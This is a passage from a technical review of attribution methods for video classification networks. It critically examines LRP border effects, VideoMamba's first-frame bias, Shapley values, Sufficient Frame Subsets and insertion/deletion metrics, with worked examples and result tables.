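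For the trained network, B was 0.0010, C was −0.0168 and D was 0.1085. With the frames numbered from 1 to 16, the parabola gives frame 1 a share of 0.0010 − 0.0168 + 0.1085 = 0.093. Frame 8 gets 0.038 and frame 16 gets 0.096. An even spread would give each frame 0.0625. The table shows the same calculation for sensitivity analysis and for an untrained copy of C3D with random weights. The published coefficients are rounded, so the shares are approximate.

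| Network and method | B | L | First frame | Frame 8 | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, LRP | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Trained, sensitivity analysis | 0.0018 | −0.0012 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Untrained, LRP | −0.0005 | −0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

On the fitted LRP curve, the four outermost frames hold just over a third of the relevance, compared with a quarter if it were spread evenly. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of Video Data by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2019) therefore slightly overstates the border effect when it describes it as a tendency to look mainly at frames near the clip's boundaries. The fitted curve is a parabola, which rises smoothly towards both ends whatever the data look like, so B can't show whether relevance climbs gradually or jumps in the last frame or two.

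The untrained control network has the same layers as the trained one, and the same LRP rules produced its maps, yet its relevance is highest in the middle frames. Anders and colleagues explain that these frames have more connections to the output. In a layer with filters three frames wide, three filter positions cover a frame in the middle but only two cover the first frame. C3D's layout and the LRP rules therefore don't always push relevance to the ends of the clip, so training must have reversed the pattern.

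### Spacing the frames further apart

Anders and colleagues interpret the border effect as the network trying to see beyond a clip that is too short. If so, the effect should weaken when the clip covers more time. They tested this by changing the step size, the distance in the video between one input frame and the next, while leaving the network unchanged. C3D was trained with a step of 1. They doubled the step repeatedly from 1/16, where all 16 input frames are the same, to 32, where a clip spans about 16 seconds at 30 frames per second.

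The border effect was strong at small steps and weakened as the step grew, which they take as confirmation. They also cite a demolition derby clip with barely any motion, whose end frames had more relevance than those in their other examples.

The step size also affected accuracy. Anders and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest scores. Accuracy was low at the smallest steps, peaked at a step of 2, and then fell until the step reached 16. The peak was about one percentage point above the baseline of 60 per cent, and this gain required no retraining.

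The one-point gain in accuracy at a step of 2 doesn't show that the border effect was harming the network. Beyond a step of 2, the effect kept weakening but accuracy fell. A step of 2 also makes the clip span about a second of video instead of half a second, which could help however the relevance is distributed. The gain is also small. If the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 videos as the maps, it amounts to a net ten videos, and 2 was the highest-scoring of ten step sizes. Showing that a step of 2 is better would require testing on new videos.

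### Other explanations for the border effect

The network receives nothing from outside the clip, and its weights are fixed after training, so it can't adapt to a short clip by relying more on the end frames. The explanation only makes sense if it means that C3D learned during training to rely on the end frames because they are closest to what the clip leaves out. With a step of 1/16, all 16 frames are identical, so the end frames contain no information that the middle frames lack. A strong border effect in such a clip must come from how the network or the attribution method treats positions, even if the network learned that treatment because it was useful during training.

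Redundancy between neighbouring frames could be that reason. At 30 frames per second, frames 8 and 9 are almost the same picture. An object moving steadily travels fifteen times as far between frames 1 and 16 as between frames 8 and 9. A network that measures movement therefore gets its clearest signal by comparing the two ends. With a larger step, frames near each other differ enough to show movement clearly, so this explanation also predicts that the border effect will weaken, without requiring the network to look for anything beyond the clip.

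Padding is a third possibility. C3D adds zeros before the first frame and after the last so that its filters can cover the ends. Suppose a hidden channel has the value 5 in every frame of a motionless clip, and a filter subtracts each frame's value from the next. Inside the clip, this gives 5 − 5 = 0. At the first frame, the filter subtracts the padding instead, which gives 5 − 0 = 5. A filter that subtracts in the other direction gives 5 at the last frame. Filters that respond to change would therefore activate only at the ends of a motionless clip, and all their relevance would go there. When the frames are further apart, real movement also activates these filters inside the clip, so the relevance is no longer concentrated at the ends.

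This would account for the whole step-size result, including the strong effect for a single repeated frame. The untrained control doesn't rule it out, because random filters rarely cancel a constant value and so respond to still content throughout the clip, whereas training can produce filters that do cancel it. The 2018 experiments didn't vary the padding. Padding with copies of the end frames instead of blanks would be a simple test.

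The LRP rules could also contribute. Repeated z+ steps can make a map almost independent of a network's later layers, in which case the border effect might reflect only what C3D's early layers had learned. But sensitivity analysis, which doesn't use the z+ rule, showed an even stronger border effect. The rule therefore can't be the only cause, although both methods pass back through the same padded layers.

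There is good evidence that training produced the border effect in C3D, but weak evidence that the network was compensating for short clips. The step-size test doesn't distinguish that explanation from redundancy or padding, because all three predict the same trend.

### Late frames and title screens

The evidence for the lookahead effect is less consistent. LRP gave a small positive slope, while sensitivity analysis gave a larger negative one, so their results conflict on whether later frames matter more.

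Anders and colleagues suspected that the lookahead effect came from opening screens, since many videos begin with a title or the creator's name. They moved the 16-frame window through the videos in steps of 8 frames, from the beginning to frame 256. With LRP, the slope was high at offsets of 0, 8 and 16 frames, then became low and stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the effect comes largely from how YouTube videos begin. In clips from the start of a video, the early frames are more likely to contain nothing about the sport, and the network rightly gives them little weight.

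Title screens might also help explain why the two slopes have opposite signs, because sensitivity analysis marks places where a change would affect the score. In a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, an example from Samek and colleagues, it would mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence for a rooster. Similarly, small changes to a title screen may affect the score for "kayaking" considerably, even if the screen contributes nothing to that score. The two slopes are compatible if they measure different things, but "the network relies on late frames" is a claim about contributions, and only the LRP result supports it.

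### How many frames each prediction uses

The border effect concerns frames at most half a second apart. Fan, Kim and colleagues (*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, 2022) studied networks whose input covers the whole video. They divided each video into 8, 16 or 32 equal segments and took one frame from each. Their main networks were I3D, which uses 3D convolutions, and TAM2D, which processes frames with 2D filters and exchanges information between the same positions in different frames.

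These networks produce a score at each frame position and average the scores to classify the video. Fan and colleagues could therefore ask how many other frames each position draws on. Their measure works as follows:

1. For the class score at frame i, compute the relevance a(i,j) of every input frame j, using contrastive LRP.
2. Find the shortest unbroken run of frames that includes frame i and holds at least 97.5 per cent of this relevance. Its length is the frame's temporal range.
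3. Average the ranges of all frames, giving more weight to frames with higher class scores and none to frames with negative scores.

Suppose the relevance for frame 3 of an 8-frame clip is split into 0.10 for frame 2, 0.60 for frame 3 itself, 0.25 for frame 4 and 0.05 for frame 5. Frames 2 to 4 hold 95 per cent of the relevance, which isn't enough, so the range has to include frame 5 and is therefore 4.

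They averaged the measure over clips that the network classified correctly with a score above 0.5. The table gives the results for networks built on ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design.

| Network | Input frames | Range, Kinetics-400 | Range, Something-Something V2 | Accuracy, Kinetics-400 | Accuracy, Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 69.6% | 58.9% |
| TAM2D | 8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 70.5% | 60.2% |
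| I3D | 16 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 72.5% | 62.2% |
| TAM2D | 16 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 73.1% | 63.0% |

The range is longer on Something-Something V2, as expected, since the order of events matters more in that dataset. Doubling the input from 8 to 16 frames adds only one or two frames to the range, so each position in the network uses a shorter stretch of the video, even though the network as a whole becomes more accurate. For I3D on Kinetics-400, the range falls from 69 per cent of the video to 41 per cent.

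Networks with a longer range weren't more accurate. TAM2D has a shorter range than I3D in every row of the table and is slightly more accurate. Across 15 networks trained on reduced versions of the datasets, the correlation between range and accuracy was −0.004 for Kinetics and −0.023 for Something-Something V2. With only 15 networks, a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result mainly rules out a strong link.

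The range also did not match people's views of which actions need motion. In earlier work, annotators had picked out 18 classes in Something-Something V2 in which temporal information matters. Only four of these were among the 18 classes with the longest range in I3D, compared with about two expected by chance.

One reason may be that the range depends heavily on the network's architecture. When Fan and colleagues widened the temporal filters of a 16-frame TAM2D from 3 frames to 7, the range rose from 8.0 to 13.4 while accuracy fell from 68.6 to 68.1 per cent. The z+ rule, which they used for the convolutions, passes relevance to every input with a positive contribution, however small, and the 97.5 per cent threshold is high enough to include weak contributions. Wider filters would therefore lengthen the range even if the network made little use of the additional frames. Comparing each network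 with an untrained copy, as Anders and colleagues did for C3D, would show how much of the range comes from training.

Fan and colleagues also checked the measure by keeping only a window of neighbouring frames for each frame position. They replaced everything before the window with copies of its first frame and everything after it with copies of its last, recorded the score at that position alone, and then averaged the scores across positions as usual. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about 8 frames on Kinetics-400 and 10 on Something-Something V2, even for networks with 32 input frames. Windows set by the measured ranges matched the accuracy of fixed windows of similar size.

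This is good evidence, independent of LRP, that each position needs only the frames near it. It doesn't mean that the classifier could manage with 8 frames of the video, because the windows for different positions together cover all of it. Fan and colleagues suspect that this averaging is why the networks don't learn longer connections. They retrained 16-frame TAM2D networks on Something-Something V2 to take their output from fewer positions. With a single output position, the range increased, as they had predicted, but accuracy fell from 62.5 to 54.0 per cent.

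A method unrelated to LRP gave a similar result. In *Interpreting Video Features*, Manttari (2020) learned a mask over time to find the part of a clip that mattered most, and compared a 3D convolutional network with a recurrent one, which processes frames in sequence. The convolutional network concentrated on shorter events than the recurrent one did.

### Ends or middle, depending on the videos

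The border effect may depend on the dataset rather than being general to video classifiers. According to the main text of Fan and colleagues' paper, the frames at the beginning and end contributed more on Kinetics-400, while the middle frames contributed more on Something-Something V2. I3D and TAM2D gave similar results.

The Kinetics half of this finding is uncertain. An appendix compares evenly spaced frames with consecutive ones, but its wording attributes two contrasting patterns, more relevance at the ends and more in the middle, to the evenly spaced frames. It explains the higher relevance at the ends by saying that the start and end of a run of consecutive frames tend to differ most, which only makes sense for consecutive frames. If Fan and colleagues meant to attribute that pattern to consecutive frames, relevance in their Kinetics networks was higher at the ends of short, dense clips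 and in the middle of whole videos. This would contradict their main text but fit the step-size result for C3D, where the border effect weakened as the spacing between frames increased.

The result for Something-Something V2 has independent support from *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020), which measured frame contributions on the same dataset by adding and removing frames, with no backward pass through the network. It used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players, with frames as the players. A frame's value is the change in the class score when it is added to a set of other frames, averaged over every order in which the frames can be added.

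Suppose a clip has two frames, and the class score is 0.1 with no frames, 0.5 with frame 1 alone, 0.3 with frame 2 alone and 0.6 with both. Frame 1 adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.35. Frame 2 adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the score with both frames and the score with none. Removing frames normally means replacing them with something else, but Price and Damen avoided this by training small networks for every number of frames from one to eight and combining their outputs.

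For a network called TRN, which compares frames in order, the middle frames had higher Shapley values on average than those at the edges. TRN has no temporal padding like C3D's, and Shapley values don't involve the z+ rule, so the agreement with Fan and colleagues is fairly convincing. The pattern most likely comes from the videos. The people who filmed them had to perform one short action, and they probably often started recording shortly before it and stopped shortly after.

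The average hides differences between classes. For "plugging something into something", the late frames had the highest values, because only they distinguish this class from one in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. For "moving something and something away from each other", the early frames contributed most. The first and last frames had lower average values but were often the single most helpful or most harmful frame of a video. An average profile can therefore describe a dataset well but be a poor guide to a single clip.

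Price and Damen also measured how much frame attributions depend on the method. On TRN, their values had a correlation of 0.60 with integrated gradients and 0.56 with Grad-CAM. On TSN, a simpler network that averages the scores of separate frames, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.89. The methods agree best when the network combines frames in a simple way, so an averaged profile from a single method is least reliable for the networks in which timing matters most.

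They also found that neighbouring frames receive similar values. When they replaced one of 16 frames with another from one, two or three places away in the video, its value changed more the further away the replacement was. A peak at frame 7 in a profile may therefore mean little more than that something around frame 7 mattered.

### Scan order and the first frame

In a state-space model, position matters for another reason. At each patch, VideoMamba multiplies its running state by A and adds B times the patch. It scans the sequence forwards and backwards, and the classifier uses the state at the class token, a special entry at the front of the sequence. In the forward scan, the class token comes before any patch, so it has no information about the video. In the backward scan, it comes last, directly after the patches of the first frame, which Trędowicz and colleagues call frame 0.

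The state decays at each step. Suppose, for simplicity, that A is 0.5, so the state halves at each step, and that each of three frames adds 8 to it. The backward scan starts with frame 2, whose contribution has halved twice, to 2, when the scan reaches the class token. Frame 1 contributes 4 and frame 0 contributes 8, so frame 0 supplies 57 per cent of the final state although all the frames added the same amount.

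Attribution maps reflect this order. Trędowicz and colleagues computed maps for VideoMamba-S, the middle of three model sizes, on 300 Kinetics-400 clips with 16 input frames each. Frame 0 had the highest relevance in 86.7 per cent of the clips under Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and in 67.0 per cent under MambaLRP. If every frame were equally likely to rank highest, the figure would be 6.2 per cent. In all nine combinations of three model sizes and three datasets, frame 0 ranked highest more often than chance under Layer-CAM, MambaLRP and integrated gradients.

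They also gave the models 40 clips of random noise, in which no frame has more content than another. MambaLRP's frame scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last in the model trained on Something-Something V2, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number. The correlation was −0.51 in the Kinetics-400 model. The pattern can therefore occur without any meaningful content in the video.

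### How READ traces the final state

Trędowicz and colleagues designed their own method, READ, to use the scan without inheriting its preference for the first frame. For a given clip, the model's A, B and C are fixed numbers, so one can write the final state as a sum with one term per patch:

h_T = Σ (A_T·A_(T−1)·…·A_(s+1))·B_s·x_s, summed over the scan positions s

Each term is what the patch at position s added, after all the later decay. In the example above, the terms are 2, 4 and 8. This part of the method is exact and needs only one forward pass. Turning the terms into relevance scores takes several more steps:

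1. **Relate each term to the class.** VideoMamba consists of 24 or 32 blocks that each add to a shared list of numbers, and it rescales this list to a standard length before classifying. If the list is (3, 4), adding another (3, 4) doubles it, but the rescaling undoes the change. READ therefore gives no credit for contributions that only lengthen the list. It uses the gradient of the class score, averaged along the path by which each block changes the list.
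2. **Correct the position.** A small convolution before each scan mixes neighbouring patches, so READ passes some of a patch's credit back to the patches that supplied it.
3. **Reduce weak and conflicting evidence.** READ keeps the 96 most influential channels in each block. It also multiplies a patch's score by the square of its agreement, which is the size of the sum of its contributions divided by the sum of their sizes. Contributions of 3 and −2 have an agreement of 1/5, so their total of 1 shrinks to 0.04.
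4. **Score the frames.** READ averages the patch scores in a frame and divides the average by the square root of a position factor. The factor measures how much could reach the class token from that frame, whatever it shows and whichever class one asks about.

The first step is also the main reason READ favours frame 0 less. The scan enlarges frame 0's contributions both for and against the class, and in noise the two tend to cancel. On the noise clips, READ's correlation between score and frame number was 0.07 for Something-Something V2, much like that of a random map. When Trędowicz and colleagues used the gradient at the end of the path instead of the average along it, the correlation fell to −0.30.

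Cancellation can't remove the effect entirely, because a frame with larger contributions will have both the highest and the lowest score more often than other frames. The position factor in the fourth step reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. On Kinetics-400, READ still ranked frame 0 highest in 28.0 per cent of clips with VideoMamba-S, and its correlation on noise was −0.29.

READ's scores don't add up to the class score. The division within each block is exact, but READ doesn't account for how later blocks transform what earlier ones added, and the last two steps change the totals again. A READ frame score is useful for ranking frames, but unlike P(t) for C3D, it isn't a share of the prediction.

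### Bias in the map or in the network

Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for frame 0 as a bias of the older methods. But the decay is part of VideoMamba, and the class token receives frame 0 with the least loss. If this makes the network depend more on frame 0, a faithful map should show it. The noise test doesn't determine whether the preference is a bias, because the network's response to noise may also depend most on frame 0.

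Trędowicz and colleagues tested faithfulness with insertion and deletion curves, which track the class probability as one restores or hides the highest-ranked parts of a clip. They measured the gap between the areas under the two curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking. The table compares this gap for whole frames with how often each method ranked frame 0 highest, again for VideoMamba-S. The third dataset, COIN, consists of instructional videos of 180 tasks. Its clips have 32 frames, so the probability of ranking frame 0 highest by chance falls to 3.1 per cent.

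| Dataset and measure | Layer-CAM | Integrated gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2, frame 0 highest | 89.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% |
| Something-Something V2, faithfulness gap | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
| Kinetics-400, frame 0 highest | 86.7% | 14.7% | 67.0% | 28.0% |
| Kinetics-400, faithfulness gap | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| COIN, frame 0 highest | 71.7% | 9.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
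| COIN, faithfulness gap | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 0.298 |

A method that ranks frame 0 first less often isn't necessarily more faithful. On Kinetics-400, integrated gradients ranked it first less often than READ did, yet its gap was only half as large. On Something-Something V2, READ ranked frame 0 first at close to the chance rate, but MambaLRP ranked the frames better. READ's result there improved from 0.154 to 0.174 when Trędowicz and colleagues left out the convolution correction, the suppression of weak and conflicting evidence, and the position factor. On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP ranked frame 0 first more than twice as often as READ, and the two methods were almost equally faithful. At least some of the relevance that MambaLRP gives to the first frame may therefore be justified.

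READ has a clearer advantage on COIN, where annotators have marked when each step of a task happens. READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the marked step in 53 to 59 per cent of clips, depending on the size of the model. For MambaLRP the figure was 47 to 50 per cent, about the same as picking frames at random. However, these figures measure agreement with the annotators, and a network may recognise a task such as opening a bottle from frames outside the marked step.

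MambaLRP was always better than READ at locating evidence within frames. With VideoMamba-S, its gap for patches within frames was 0.536 on Kinetics-400, compared with 0.433 for READ. When Trędowicz and colleagues ranked all patches of all frames together, MambaLRP came first for every dataset and model size. It also ranked whole frames better than READ on all three datasets with the smallest model. The average ranks of the two methods were too close to separate over 54 combinations of dataset, model size, level and way of hiding parts of the clip.

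READ's practical advantage is its low memory use. A version that processes one block at a time needs about 0.05 gigabytes beyond what classification takes, compared with 3.46 gigabytes for the fast implementation of MambaLRP, and both take roughly a tenth of a second per clip. This makes it easier to compute frame profiles for thousands of clips on modest hardware. Anyone who does so on Kinetics-400 should also run the noise clips, because READ's scores there still fall from the first frame to the last even when the clip contains only noise.

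## Experiments that remove pixels and frames

Removal methods hide part of the clip, run the unchanged network again and record how far the class score falls. Unlike backward methods such as LRP, they don't need a rule for dividing relevance, a rule that can itself shape the map. Because they need only the network's input and output, the same procedure works for a 3D convolutional network, a transformer or a state-space model. Supporters also think these methods come closer to showing what the network needs to reach its answer, which is what people usually want to know.

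The four-pixel network, for example, has a class score of 6. Setting the pixels of frame 1 to zero lowers the score to 4, a drop of 2. Setting the pixels of frame 2 to zero instead lowers it to 3, a drop of 3. The two drops add up to 5 rather than 6 because each measures the effect of a separate change, and such effects need not add up to the score.

A frame is necessary if the prediction changes without it, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same with that frame alone. When two frames are nearly identical, each may be sufficient but neither necessary, so hiding them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removal methods differ mainly in how they handle such redundancy.

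### Occlusion with still and moving blocks

Occlusion, the simplest removal method, slides a blank patch over a picture and records the drop in the class score at each position. For video, the patch becomes a block that covers several frames. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, tried a block of 8 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, moved in steps of 2 frames and 8 pixels. The block stays in one place across its frames, so it covers a passing skateboarder in some of them and misses the skateboarder in others.

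They therefore developed a version that follows the motion:

1. Place 196 points on the first frame, 8 pixels apart, with a square of 16 by 16 pixels around each.
2. Estimate the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and move the points along with it. Each square traces a tube through the clip, which ends early if its point leaves the picture.
3. Join each tube to the tubes whose movements are most similar, so that one mask can cover a whole person.
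4. Blank out the joined tubes and run the network. The lower the class score, the more important the hidden area.

The tubes usually run through the whole clip, so the map is much better at showing where the evidence is than when it appears. If a blank shape follows a diver's path, a network that responds to motion might still recognise the dive from the shape's movement.

Computing one map took 0.73 seconds, compared with 4.76 for the fixed block. A faster version took 0.44 seconds by estimating each mask's effect instead of running the network for each one. The estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the pixels, so this version is in effect a gradient method. In the four-pixel network, the estimated effect of blanking frame 2 is 2·3 − 2·1 = 4, but the actual effect is 3 because h2 can't fall below zero.

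### Optimised masks

Occlusion tests only the shapes that someone has chosen in advance. Trying every combination of pixels is impossible, but an optimiser can search for a good one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, gave every pixel in every frame a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred version. For a fixed share v of the clip, they looked for the mask M that gives the highest class probability:

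maximise f(M·x + (1 − M)·blur(x)), where M keeps a share v of the clip

Repeating the search with different values of v gives the smallest share of the clip that preserves the prediction. On kitchen videos labelled by object, a 3D network called R(2+1)D needed 6.4 per cent on average. A recurrent network, which first extracts features from each frame, needed 15.7 per cent. On videos from UCF101, the figures were 17.0 and 28.0 per cent respectively.

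Li and colleagues suggest that when a frame keeps only a tiny sharp region, its features become too weak for the recurrent part of the network to use. The minimum share therefore also depends on how well a network copes with blur, so this comparison doesn't necessarily mean that the recurrent network uses more evidence.

An optimiser can also find scattered pixels that raise the score but mean nothing to a person, much like the adversarial patterns that fool image classifiers. Li and colleagues added a penalty to discourage such patterns by favouring compact regions that last over several frames. Without the penalty, the masks for R(2+1)D tended to keep more of the first and last frames. This resembles the border effect in C3D, although no LRP rule was involved here.

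They regarded the preference for end frames as a flaw in the masks. For R(2+1)D, on clips that combined a kitchen action with adjacent footage, the smoothing penalty raised the share of clips whose highest-ranked frame fell within the action from 34 to 47 per cent. This agrees better with the annotators, but if the network does depend on the end frames, smoothing the mask may hide that dependence.

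### Shapley values for frames

Shapley values address redundancy by considering every combination of frames. For a clip of n frames, the value of frame i is

φ_i = Σ w(S)·[f(S with i) − f(S)], summed over all sets S of other frames,

with w(S) = |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!, where |S| is the number of frames in S. The weights give the same result as averaging over every order in which one could add the frames.

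In the four-pixel network with black replacements, frame 1 adds 3 to the score if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Frame 2 adds 4 or 3, so its value is 3.5, and the two values sum to the full score of 6. If two duplicate frames give a score of 10, alone or together, each has a Shapley value of 5, whereas removing either one does not change the score.

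Price and Damen chose this rule because it is the only one that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the score with all the frames and the score with none. Two frames that always add the same amount must have equal values. If a frame always adds at least as much to one class's score as to another's, its value for that class must be at least as high. For the clip with no frames, they used each class's frequency in the training data as its score.

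The drawback is the amount of computation. Sixteen frames have 65,536 subsets, and exact values for one 49-frame video would have taken about 10¹⁴ evaluations. Price and Damen reduced this to 49,000 by sampling. On 16-frame clips, values computed from less than 19 per cent of the subsets had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact values.

They also discarded frames according to their values. On average, about four of the eight frames lowered the score for the correct class. Discarding four frames by Shapley value raised TRN's accuracy by 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Grad-CAM and 7 per cent for integrated gradients. As the paper acknowledges, the rankings used the correct label, so a classifier that has to find the label itself can't get this gain. But the result shows that a network can do worse with more frames, which a map of positive relevance would never reveal.

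Wijayasingha objects in *MoCKEFA* that the values explain Price and Damen's combination of small networks rather than the original classifier, which may behave differently. This objection matters most for a network built for a fixed number of frames, and less for TRN, which is designed to combine different numbers of frames.

*MoCKEFA* groups frames to reduce the number of players, without changing the network. It starts with the first two frames and checks which one better represents both. It then adds one frame at a time to the group, and starts a new group when the network's confidence drops by more than a threshold. At one setting, this reduced 16 frames to an average of 4.5 groups on UCF101 and 6.4 on Something-Something V2. Each group counts as one player, so six groups need only 64 evaluations.

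When one repeated frame replaced each group of frames, the network still predicted the original class for 98.3 per cent of UCF101 clips, but for only 90.5 per cent of Something-Something V2 clips. The shortened version is therefore a poor basis for explaining the original prediction for nearly one in ten Something-Something V2 clips.

### Sufficient Frame Subsets

A Shapley value gives every frame a share, even when two or three frames would be enough. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets*, published in October 2026, Wijayasingha looks for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction on their own. The method adapts a procedure that Brandon Carter and colleagues developed for text, images and genomic data:

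1. Hide each frame in turn and record the probability of the predicted class. Permanently remove the frame whose absence leaves the highest probability.
2. Repeat with the remaining frames until none are left. The frames that last longest rank highest.
3. Add frames back, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probability is close enough to the original. These frames form a sufficient subset.
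4. Set the subset aside and repeat the search on the other frames, until they can no longer support the prediction.

"Close enough" means that the relative drop, [f(x) − f(x_S)] ÷ f(x), is at most a threshold τ, where x_S is the clip with only the frames in S. Wijayasingha mostly used τ = 0.1. At that threshold, if the classifier gives the full clip a probability of 0.80, it must give a sufficient subset at least 0.72.

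The network still needs its usual number of frames, so the method uses forward-fill, which replaces each removed frame with the nearest earlier frame that was kept, or the nearest later one if no earlier frame was kept. If only frames 3 and 12 of a 16-frame clip remain, the network receives frame 3 eleven times and then frame 12 five times.

The first two steps, known as backward selection, handle redundancy well. If two frames are near-duplicates, removing one early has little effect on the prediction, but removing the other then has a larger effect. The procedure never reverses a removal, so it may miss the smallest subset. Fully ranking the frames of a 16-frame clip takes 135 evaluations (16 + 15 + … + 2), and each further subset requires another search.

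For MC3-18, a network with both 2D and 3D filters, the subsets on UCF101 averaged 1.1 frames. The network's accuracy was 84 per cent on these subsets and 85 per cent on the full clips. For most of these videos, one frame repeated 16 times was enough. On Something-Something V2, TimeSformer needed 2.8 of its 8 frames on average and kept its accuracy of 48 per cent.

The subsets from one clip don't overlap, so each shows a different way to reach the same answer. On Something-Something V2, V-JEPA 2, a large video transformer, had 3.6 subsets per clip and an accuracy of 67 per cent, while TimeSformer had 1.9 subsets and 48 per cent. Wijayasingha suggests that networks with more alternatives are more robust. That may be true, but V-JEPA 2 takes 16 frames and TimeSformer takes 8, so V-JEPA 2 could have more subsets even if it weren't more robust.

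The method is perhaps most useful for studying mistakes. In one clip, someone pretended to put an object into a backpack, and V-JEPA 2 predicted "stuffing something into something". The subsets for that prediction came mainly from the early frames. A subset for the correct class included frame 11, in which the person took the object out again. When the network received only that subset, the probability of the correct class rose from 0.09 to 0.91.

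The network could therefore recognise the pretence from the available frames, but it gave a different answer when shown the full clip. This case may not generalise, because the search looked specifically for frames that favour the correct class. With tens of thousands of possible subsets, some may favour a class by chance. Running the same search for several wrong classes would show how easily this happens.

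### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers also use removal to compare attribution methods, usually with two curves. For a deletion curve, they hide the pixels or frames from most to least important and plot the class probability after each step. For an insertion curve, they start with everything hidden and restore the pixels or frames in the same order. The score is the area under each curve (AUC). A good ranking should give a low deletion AUC, because the probability falls quickly, and a high insertion AUC, because it recovers quickly. Deletion mostly tests whether the top-ranked parts are necessary for the prediction, and insertion mostly tests whether they are sufficient.

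Uchiyama and colleagues compared several methods on 3,783 UCF101 test videos. The table gives their results for R3D, a 3D convolutional network.

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.203 | 0.656 |
| Fixed block | 0.149 | 0.631 |
| Moving tubes | 0.155 | 0.671 |
| Moving tubes, gradient estimate | 0.196 | 0.618 |
| Optimised masks of Li and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.555 |

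The optimised masks have the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Uchiyama and colleagues attribute the poor insertion score to maps that aren't coherent in space and time. Hiding scattered pixels can destroy a prediction quickly, but restoring the same pixels doesn't produce a recognisable object. Tubes that follow the motion scored better on insertion than the fixed block but slightly worse on deletion. On R(2+1)D they scored better on both, so following the motion seems to help, though not by much.

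Wijayasingha used insertion to compare rankings of whole frames:

| Network and dataset | Sufficient Frame Subsets | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Sampled Shapley values | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18, UCF101 | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| R3D-18, UCF101 | 0.699 | 0.597 | 0.543 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| V-JEPA 2, Something-Something V2 | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.511 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
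| TimeSformer, Something-Something V2 | 0.657 | 0.477 | 0.410 | 0.463 | 0.460 |

Sufficient Frame Subsets has the best score in every row, but its search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the score measures. At each step, backward selection keeps the set of frames with the highest probability, and the insertion curve goes through those sets in reverse. A high score therefore confirms that the search works, but it is weak evidence that the ranking would also score best on a test with a different aim, such as deletion.

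Shapley values score oddly close to a random order. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha tested Shapley values for frames on UCF101 with a similar network, and they beat a random order. The sampling in the later comparison may have been too coarse. If so, the table is weak evidence about Shapley values themselves.

### Whether insertion favours larger masks

Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion rewards a mask for being large. Their proof compares a smaller mask, which keeps a share a1 of the clip, with a larger one that keeps a share a2. It makes four assumptions:

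- The mask values are close to 0 or 1, so a mask divides the clip into kept and dropped parts.
- The smaller mask lies inside the larger one, and both rank the parts they share in the same order.
- Restoring more of the clip never lowers the class probability, and the gains inside a mask get smaller as the test proceeds.
- Parts outside a mask add nothing until the whole clip is back.

If the larger mask's curve rises with a slope of at least σ between a1 and a2, then

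AUC2 − AUC1 ≥ ½·σ·(a2 − a1)²

Suppose the masks keep 10 and 30 per cent of the clip, and the probability is 0.6 after the first 10 per cent. The smaller mask's curve stays at 0.6, while the larger mask's curve keeps climbing with a slope of 1 and reaches 0.8 at 30 per cent. The triangle between the curves has an area of ½·1·0.2² = 0.02, which is the guaranteed advantage. In this example, the larger mask also stays 0.2 ahead over the remaining 70 per cent, which adds 0.14.

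The last assumption is hard to accept. The extra parts of the larger mask must raise the probability when the test restores them as part of that mask, but not when it restores them after the smaller mask. If both tests restore the same pixel last, the two clips are identical just before that step, yet the assumptions give them different probabilities. The proof therefore describes an idealised case whose conditions real masks can hardly meet.

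In the same paper, Vasu and colleagues ran an experiment that doesn't depend on these assumptions. They built masks by taking a fixed proportion of the pixels from a gradient-based ranking and the rest at random, then enlarged the masks from 5 to 60 per cent of the clip. With 90 per cent of the pixels from the ranking, the insertion score rose from 0.314 to 0.505, while the deletion score fell only from 0.242 to 0.218. With 10 per cent, insertion rose from 0.282 to 0.328 and deletion fell from 0.268 to 0.236.

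Mask size affects insertion scores more than deletion scores. Part of a larger mask's higher insertion score is justified, though, because with the same proportion of well-chosen pixels, it contains more of them. Size also affects deletion, where lower scores are better and the larger masks scored lower every time.

Which method scores better can depend on the choice of curve. Vasu and colleagues learn separate masks for appearance and motion. On the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, their appearance masks kept 10.3 per cent of the pixels, while the masks from the method of Li and colleagues kept 66.1 per cent. The larger masks had the better insertion AUC (0.57 against 0.44), but the smaller ones had the better deletion AUC (0.10 against 0.23). Reporting mask size alongside both curves would let readers judge the trade-off.

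### What replaces the missing part

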